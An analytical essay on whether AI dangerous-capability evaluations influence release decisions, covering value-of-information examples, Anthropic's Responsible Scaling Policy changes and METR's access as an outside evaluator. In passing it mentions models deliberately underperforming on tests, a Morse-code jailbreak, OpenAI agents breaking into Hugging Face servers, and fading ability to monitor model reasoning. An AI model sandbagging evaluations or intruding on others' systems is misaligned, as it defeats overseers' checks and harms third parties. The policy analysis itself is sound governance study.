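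Nobody can estimate these numbers with confidence for a real model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models the release of AI systems as a game, treats the cost of delay as specific to each company and release and not directly observable. It therefore tries a range of costs to find the band in which the decision is not already settled. In the invented example, that band runs from 2.4 to 47. Outside it, the test has no value because the result would not change the decision. The test is most valuable, at 6.3, when holding back costs 10, where the two choices are equally good without it.

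### Four conditions

In the second term of the formula, someone chooses an action after seeing the result. To choose, that person needs a real alternative as well as the three things that define a decision-maker: a timely result, the power to act, and a willingness to act differently if the result is different.

A person can only take account of a test result they have seen before they decide. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) represents this condition with an arrow from the observation to the action. A result that arrives after release has no value for the release decision, although it may still help with a later decision to restrict or withdraw the model. Waiting for a result can also do harm. In the example, if the delay caused a loss of more than 4.6, it would be sensible to release the model without waiting for the test. Toxicologists face the same trade-off. *A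 value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* weighs how much a chemical test reduces uncertainty against how long it takes and what it costs, and a quick, rough test may be worth more than a slow, precise one.

Authority is harder to judge from outside, because companies pass results to people with very different powers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which the chief executive and a second officer decide whether to deploy a model, then share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and an oversight trust before going ahead. The quoted passage gives the board and the trust a right to this information but no vote on the release. A board can usually replace a chief executive, but its members would have to be willing to take a much more drastic step than a veto.

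Someone with full authority may still have only one practical option. A company that has already spent the money it expects to earn from a launch, for example, may be unable in practice to hold the model back. But release and holding back are seldom the only choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers use evaluation results to decide on technical safeguards, restricted access, delay or further investigation. Such middle options can make a worthless test valuable. In the earlier case where holding back costs 50, the test was worth nothing. If the developer could also offer the model to vetted customers only, which costs 10 and cuts the harm from a dangerous model to 30, it would restrict the flagged models and release the others freely. The test would then be worth 3.9.

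The remaining condition is that the result could change the decision. This depends as much on the decision-maker's prior beliefs and what they stand to lose as on the test. An executive who is already sure that a model is harmless, or who thinks that stopping would ruin the company, will need an extraordinary result to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether findings inform deployment decisions, and warns that other priorities may override accurate results. Even when another priority overrides a result, the test had value before it was run if a somewhat worse score would have changed the decision.

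### Designing the test around the decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at the security firm Pattern Labs, advises designers to identify who will use an evaluation, and for which decision, before building anything. The designers then describe the threat, work out which capabilities an attacker would most need from the model, and set the level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

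One case illustrates all four steps. A decision-maker has to choose whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The test's designers first ask whether the test will be the only basis for the decision, and whether experts will interpret the score or a system will issue an automatic verdict. Here, experts will interpret it, and the decision-maker cares only about the next year and its own territory.

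These answers narrow the threat. If the territory has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to test for attacks on them. The decision-maker is also concerned only with programmers who already work at the infrastructure. They can program and know the site, so the designers don't need to test whether the model can teach them programming or research the target from outside. These programmers lack the skill to move from one machine to others on the network while still running malicious code, so that is the capability to test.

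Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold of the model writing code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10 per cent of the time. The designers can run the test against the security products that infrastructure in that territory must have. Gekker and colleagues want people to debate the threshold while designing the test and settle it before the results come in. Experts who look at the score should then be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

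A designer who started with the test might have taken an existing set of hacking puzzles and then looked for a use for the scores. Gekker and colleagues point out that several teams have tested models on puzzles from a well-known student competition, and that some of these puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, have little to do with security. Under their own method, scoring also depends on the threat. Completing the whole attack matters if the fear is that a model will act alone, but success on separate parts of the task may be enough to cause concern if the fear is that it will help a human attacker.

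Several of the pitfalls they list correspond to the two error rates in the invented example. A model that memorised the answers during training may pass without having the skill, causing a false alarm. If testers cut a model off from the internet, it may fail a task that a real attacker could use it to complete, so the test misses some dangerous models. An evaluator who knows how bad each mistake would be for the decision-maker can choose which to work hardest to avoid.

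The paper's method deals well with what the decision-maker needs to know, but its example assumes a decision-maker who has the power to refuse deployment and is ready to use it. The paper doesn't calculate the losses from refusing, and its 10 per cent threshold is an illustration, not a figure derived from the harm of an attack or of delay. If the losses from refusing were large enough, the decision-maker could still allow deployment even if the experts agreed that the model had crossed the threshold. The paper is guidance from practitioners and leaves case studies and empirical checks to later work. Even so, an evaluator who followed its first step would have to write down the name of a decision-maker.

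### Hard cases

A reassuring evaluation result can be as valuable as one that stops a dangerous release, depending on what the developer would have done without the test. In the first row of the table, the developer would have released the model anyway, so the test's value comes entirely from its flags. When the loss from holding a model back is only 5, the developer would have withheld an untested model, and the test is worth 2.15 because a clean result lets it release safe models. Outsiders may be unable to tell a release that depended on a clean result from one that would have happened anyway, so this kind of influence is hard to prove.

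A test also has to meet a higher standard to provide reassurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. In one of its examples, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Suppose the invented test catches 50 per cent of dangerous models but the developer believes it catches 80 per cent. An unflagged model then has a 5.8 per cent chance of being dangerous, so if holding it back means a loss of 5, the developer should do so. Because it overestimates the test, the developer releases unflagged models instead, and its expected loss from using the test is 5.7, compared with 5 without it.

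Whether one test's result can change a decision may also depend on the result of another test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares tests of a model before and after the developer adds safeguards. If the model has no dangerous capability before safeguards are added, it may be safe to release even if it complies with every harmful request, so testing its refusals would not change the decision. If it does have such a capability, that test may settle whether the developer can offer the model with restrictions or must first build stronger safeguards.

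Some evaluators hope that governments will use today's results later, once they have the power to regulate. The value of such a result today is proportional to the chance that someone will use it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a regulator with the necessary powers appears while the result still applies, and the result would be worth 4.6 to that regulator, it is worth 0.92 today. It is worth less if the regulator could by then run a better test of its own. A record of how capabilities have grown over several years will probably stay useful longer than a score for one model, and a law might depend on that trend. Evaluators still need to identify a plausible future decision that the result could inform, rather than say only that governments may find it useful one day.

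Expecting a test can change behaviour before there is any result. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Olken measured missing spending by comparing the villages' official accounts with engineers' independent estimates of what each road should have cost. When the government told villages that the chance of an audit had risen from 4 to 100 per cent, the share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points.

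The value-of-information formula leaves out this effect because it treats the probability of danger as fixed. Suppose a developer who expects the invented test takes more care in training and cuts the chance of a dangerous model from 10 to 5 per cent. The expected loss falls by 6.3, from 10 to 3.7. The extra care accounts for 5 of that reduction, before subtracting its cost to the developer, and the information for only 1.3.

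A decision-maker is still necessary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a firm as obeying a rule only if obeying costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by what the firm would lose if caught. In the same work, an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls, and spots 80 per cent of the faults in those, has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given fault in one year and a 69 per cent chance over three. If being caught has no consequences, these probabilities give the firm no reason to obey. A developer has reason to prepare for an evaluation when it expects somebody, such as a regulator, a customer or its own board, to respond to a bad result. That person may never have to act if the developer takes enough care to avoid one.

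Finally, a result may reach thousands of people who each have a small decision to make. When the National Cyber Security Centre urged British organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours, each organisation had authority over its own network and would benefit from the repair. The value of the test behind such a warning is the sum of its value to each organisation. An organisation adds nothing to that sum if it would have made the repairs anyway or has no staff to make them.

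Informing more people helps less when the benefit of acting is shared. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to monitor the road projects. On average this had little effect, and Olken found that it reduced missing spending only where villagers could not easily leave the work to others and local elites could not take over the process. It cut missing wages but not missing materials, which fits this explanation, since workers notice when their own pay is short and have a reason to complain. People who read that an AI model can attack company networks are in a similar position. They can protect their own computers, and many will. But none of them can delay the model's release, and each would gain only a tiny share of the benefit from trying, so even among a million readers there may be no decision-maker for the release.

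## Commitments that fix the decision in advance

An if-then commitment is meant to supply the decision that the evaluators' theories of impact leave open. A company policy or a law sets a response, such as stronger safeguards or a pause in training, that must follow if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a threshold. Whoever makes the commitment chooses the response before the result arrives, when nobody knows which launch it would delay.

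A promise can change what a developer does even if the test and the harm stay the same. The invented developer that bears only 30 of the 100 in harm releases a flagged model because it expects to lose 14.1 by releasing it and 20 by holding it back. If breaking a public promise added a loss of more than 5.9, perhaps because staff would resign, the developer would hold the model back, and society would gain the 4.6 that the test makes possible. But the developer would still release the model if rewriting the promise, or deciding that the model hasn't quite reached the threshold, added a loss of only 2.

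A commitment to hold back flagged models can also be a mistake. If holding a model back lowers everyone's payoff by 50, a developer bound by that commitment does worse than one that never ran the test. So there are good reasons to let someone revise a commitment, but much then depends on who can revise it.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to contain that promise, sets out each step from threshold to response.

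A model would cross the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compared what such people could do in up to a year with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Two other thresholds concerned AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could help compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic estimated that pace at 35-fold a year in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so the higher threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold increase in a year.

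The earlier version of Anthropic's policy set no threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic promised to keep assessing the risk and to consider measures such as tiered access. Version 3.0 set no cyber threshold either. AISI's simulated network attacks therefore measure a capability for which neither version fixed a response in advance.

Anthropic started with quick automated tests. It moved to a full assessment if a model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute since the last one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Staff then mapped the likely threats, tested versions of the model without its safety training, and tried to match the performance a realistic attacker could get. They were also supposed to consider outside evaluators' findings where available. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic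 would act as though the model had crossed it, so a weak or inconclusive test would lead to more protection.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, judged whether the evidence was good enough and decided on deployment. They only had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. No particular score determined their decision. In 2024, Anthropic had replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement for a reasoned case, on the grounds that such tests could miss new risks or be too strict. This was sensible because tests go out of date quickly, but outsiders cannot check a judgement as easily as a score. Two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out the lower research threshold was getting harder and involved more subjective assessments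 than it would like.

If a model crossed the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic had to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from the model. It also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by criminals and most other attackers, but not by state programmes that specifically targeted the company. If Anthropic couldn't do this immediately, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or, if security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the company met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

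The board could change any of this if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed it and the board consulted the trust first. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. About once a year, outside reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. The policy gave a decision-maker the authority to stop a release and a stated reason to do so, but it gave nobody outside the company the power to enforce that commitment.

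*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process common to the safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then. The developer looks for precursor abilities, which it expects to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model shows precursor abilities, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions.

### What version 3.0 changed

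Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to hold back. Anthropic now promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors and involve only what it calls "highly capable" models (roughly, those that could compress two years of AI progress into one).

If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

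| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | A model reaches a threshold and Anthropic has neither the required safeguards nor equally good interim ones | Anthropic has a clear lead and no strong case for safety, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not |
| If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic makes no promise to delay a highly capable model |
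| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, but the board and the trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

If Anthropic is level with even one competitor whose safeguards are weak, neither condition applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors are safe. A binding promise would matter most in this situation, because competitive pressure would be strongest.

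Anthropic kept part of its old policy. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people with basic training who want chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It had already built those protections. It gave up a much more demanding commitment, the general promise to wait for protections it had not yet built.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable if a pause by one company would barely slow the others. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, no one will pause.

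Anthropic also had reason to doubt the judgements it made under the old rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This is the easy way out in the invented example. A severe consequence puts pressure on whoever judges whether the condition has been met, especially when the same executives are responsible for both. Now that less depends on the declaration, Anthropic may report the danger more candidly, but the report will also do less to determine what happens next.

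The new policy relies on such reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of its models' risks, including whether it believes they have crossed a threshold and why the benefits justify the remaining risks. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests in major part on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger competitors already pose. This gives a veto to two bodies that previously only received the reports, although both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

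Later revisions kept this structure. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in version 3.2 it let the trust request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The dispute over the strategy

The rewrite started an argument on internet forums about whether evaluations had been the right investment. The main critic was Oliver Habryka, who had assessed both METR and Apollo Research for grants. In his account, people worried about AI faced a choice around 2023. They could ask governments to slow development directly, for instance by limiting the computing power companies used for training. Or they could seek conditional promises, which people who doubted the danger might also accept.

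Habryka argued that most of the money and talent went into the conditional plan. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo would supply the "ifs", and people inside companies and governments would secure the "thens". But he said that no company or country truly committed itself, and no test became clear enough to trigger action. He concluded that if-then commitments were dead and that their supporters should work for rules that take effect immediately.

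His claim about money and talent is hard to check, because his figure of around 60 per cent for the share that went into such plans was only an impression. A defender of the commitments replied that the emphasis on evaluations came before the idea of if-then commitments, attracted more resources throughout, and had benefits that did not depend on the commitments. Habryka accepted that METR had worked on evaluations first, but remembered the field becoming popular only when the company policies did. Both could be right. Policy work was only a small part of METR's effort, but some of its donors and recruits may have come because of what its tests were supposed to trigger.

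In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for better capability evaluations. It cited if-then commitments as a prominent example of an approach that relied on accurate tests. It also said that governments, regulators and society needed reliable measurements to respond to advances in AI, a need that would exist even without such commitments.

Whether anyone "truly committed" depends on what counts as a commitment. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many people took Anthropic's promise literally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After the policy changed,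 Hubinger maintained that he had only said it made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. The text supports him, since Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the policy. But that right also supports Habryka's larger point, because a company that can change its conditions for a pause when it meets them has not fixed its decision in advance.

Neither Habryka nor thezvi thinks Anthropic should have paused merely to keep its word. Habryka called the old policy unworkable, and thezvi would rather a company openly drop a commitment than quietly break it. They object that people relied on the promise, in some cases to decide whether to support the company, and that people will now trust future promises less. In terms of the invented example, a developer has less to lose by breaking a promise if nobody believes it.

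The defenders also denied that the plan had failed completely. They said that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behaved, and that parts of the approach had become law. According to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's own review, the policy led Anthropic to put the ASL-3 protections in place and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. These effects are real if Anthropic is right about the cause, but Habryka wanted AI development to slow down, and a company can add a filter to its product without delaying its next model.

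The two sides disagreed about political appetite partly because they had different policies in mind. The defenders said that governments had shown little willingness to slow AI under any conditions, and even less to slow it immediately. According to thezvi, Karnofsky, who had advocated the new policy within Anthropic, took a similar view and expected no change until there was a crisis. Habryka answered that he didn't mean a sudden pause but measures that would slow development gradually, such as making developers liable for harm or halting the construction of data centres. He pointed out that American legislators had proposed both. Those proposals show some interest, but not that more lobbying in 2023 would have turned them into law. Habryka's case for moving people and money depends on what that lobbying would have achieved, and neither side had good evidence about it.

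METR replied, apparently through Barnes, that its purpose had always been the broader one of preventing surprise. It conceded that it might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past, and in 2024 they were its main proposal. That proposal's failure would not make METR's measurements useless, but it removed the clearest account of who would act on them.

### Whether the tests could support a binding rule

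Even a developer that means to keep its promise needs a test good enough to show when the promise applies. Open Philanthropy judged in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for this role. Many tests were too easy. For example, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached human level or better in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Researchers also understood too little about how capabilities grow to predict the next model's results, and outside evaluators had trouble getting access.

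Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a serious risk as well as rule one out. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the dangerous task, but passing the test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A developer that has promised an expensive pause will want stronger proof. Open Philanthropy offered to fund work on how anyone could be confident that a high score justified meaningful action on safety, among other questions, and expected to award between $200,000 and $5 million per project. That it still had to ask suggests that the link between a test result and the promised action was unfinished on the technical side too.

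Barnett and Thiergart, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put the rule into law so that a developer could not waive it. They propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that independent experts review the justifications. Development would have to stop if a test showed a sufficiently high probability of danger, or if the developer could not justify its assumptions.

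For an existing model, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. They think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is human misuse, because experts can work out what an attacker would try. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

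Forecasting the next model also requires precursor abilities to appear before the dangerous ones, with a gap long enough for someone to notice and stop. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it quadruples in just under five months, so under Anthropic's old schedule, a capability that developed faster than that could pass from harmless to dangerous between two full assessments. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can predict the size of the gap, or whether there will be one.

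Taken at face value, their rule would stop most advanced AI development now, because they believe that developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions. The halt would stand whatever the test score, though a bad score would add a second reason for it. The evaluation would therefore have no decision-theoretic value for the choice to continue until researchers could justify relying on it. Anthropic's version 2.2 also counted doubt against the developer, but it first required stronger safeguards and called for a pause only if those were missing.

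A legal rule would still need someone to apply it. Barnett and Thiergart do not say what probability of danger is "sufficiently high", and a regulator would have to settle that before a test result could trigger the rule. The rule would, however, take the decision away from the company that would lose money by stopping.

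## What evaluators may see, publish and recommend

A regulator or a company's board can act on a test result only if somebody tells them about it in time. Outside evaluators mostly test unreleased models at the developer's invitation, so their agreement with the developer determines what they can find out and whom they can tell. Four rights matter most:

- to see the model, the data behind it and the staff who know it;
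- to publish the findings;
- to warn a third party, such as a government agency, without waiting for publication;
- to recommend for or against a release, with the developer bound to consider the advice before it decides.

An evaluator with too little access may miss dangers that a better test would catch. If poor access cut the invented test's catch rate from 80 to 40 per cent, the test's value would fall from 4.6 to 1.4. At a catch rate below 22.5 per cent, the test would be worth nothing, because a flag would no longer justify holding a model back.

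The other three rights matter most when the developer would not act on the result voluntarily, as with the hypothetical developer that bears only 30 of the 100 in harm. A regulator with the power to stop the release could still act on the result, but only if it learned of the flag before the release. If the evaluator has promised secrecy, the regulator has to rely on the developer, which has a reason to withhold the result.

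### The GPT-4 test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested whether the model could gain power or resources on its own. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes said she wanted someone to check whether potentially dangerous AI systems were safe before companies built them, and certainly before they released them.

Barnes explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that when her team at ARC evaluated GPT-4, it had neither a right nor a responsibility under its non-disclosure agreement to tell anyone outside OpenAI what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release the model, and ARC lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

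One problem was that ARC had tested earlier versions of the model. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not reliably judge the released model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning.

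ARC therefore had part of the right to see and none of the other three rights. If it had found a serious danger, it could have told only OpenAI, which had the power to delay the launch. Nothing suggests that the secrecy hid such a danger. Barnes told Filan that her team had forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible, and that it happened less often than they expected.

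### From secrecy to published criticism

By 2025 METR was publishing reports on models it had tested before release. On 1 August it gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5, about a week before the model's launch. According to Sato, a member of METR's staff, METR cut three things from the public version: some context about the interim report, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and details of a checklist of assurances. He said none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

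In May 2026 METR published an unfavourable review of the risk report Anthropic had released in February. METR (2026) judged that the part on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and other problems. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

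Anthropic had shown METR unpublished material for this review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR could now read a developer's confidential evidence and tell the public that it found the argument inadequate, which ARC could not have done with GPT-4.

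### Working inside Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives outsiders nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own staff have. METR's *November 2025 progress report* set out a plan to assess the risk from each company as a whole, rather than from one model at a time. That requires knowledge of unreleased models, security and working habits, which evaluators cannot get by testing a model through an ordinary account.

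In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Later that month both companies, together with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary, so a company could break its promise to admit evaluators without breaking the law.

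Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as METR does not reveal the redacted information.

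These terms followed a dispute. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be transparent about redactions and limits on access.

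Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Both kinds of inspector have the access to see how an institution behaves from day to day. But a bank inspector reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR has no such authority behind it and was chosen by Anthropic.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

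| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge | None announced |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

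SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has promised to maintain its protections against these weapons whatever its competitors do, so an outside check on them would be especially useful. Yet SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings. A biological finding could help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic could remove the dangerous details without having a right to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

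### What METR found, and what it could publish

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

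METR began this work before the embedded arrangement, on different terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, as well as test scores for unreleased models. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

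METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

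That interval does not cover all the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic's models might be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models.

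METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure came from informal polls and interviews. A twelvefold gain for individuals is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain for the company unless something else holds the work back or people overestimate their own gains. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next year, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

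Readers cannot check much of METR's argument. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal (reported in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). It added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about it.

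Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence in confidence to a government agency, which does not sell models. The redaction categories announced in October do not include a general exemption for information that could help a competitor, so METR's reports as an embedded evaluator should be a better test of its freedom to publish.

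Access was valuable even with these redactions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report in a second report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a figure above two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

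A factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy has special rules for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration already. We can't tell from the numbers whether it has. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The baselines also differ, since Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR's comparison begins in March 2024.

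Anthropic's own leadership makes that judgement, and under the rewritten policy even a clear "yes" would not necessarily delay a model. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, and new safety and security measures.

METR's summary of its assessment covers its conclusions about risk, the evidence, the process and the limits of the analysis. It contains no recommendations. METR does not advise Anthropic to slow down, propose a safeguard or urge a government to obtain the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wanted Congress to read the full report and, following a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, to subpoena Anthropic. Congress can demand documents, so he at least identified a body that could act.

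### OpenAI's dismissals and its assessors

An evaluator inside a company relies on staff to explain the data and tell it where to look. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that involved such contacts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

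Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

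OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

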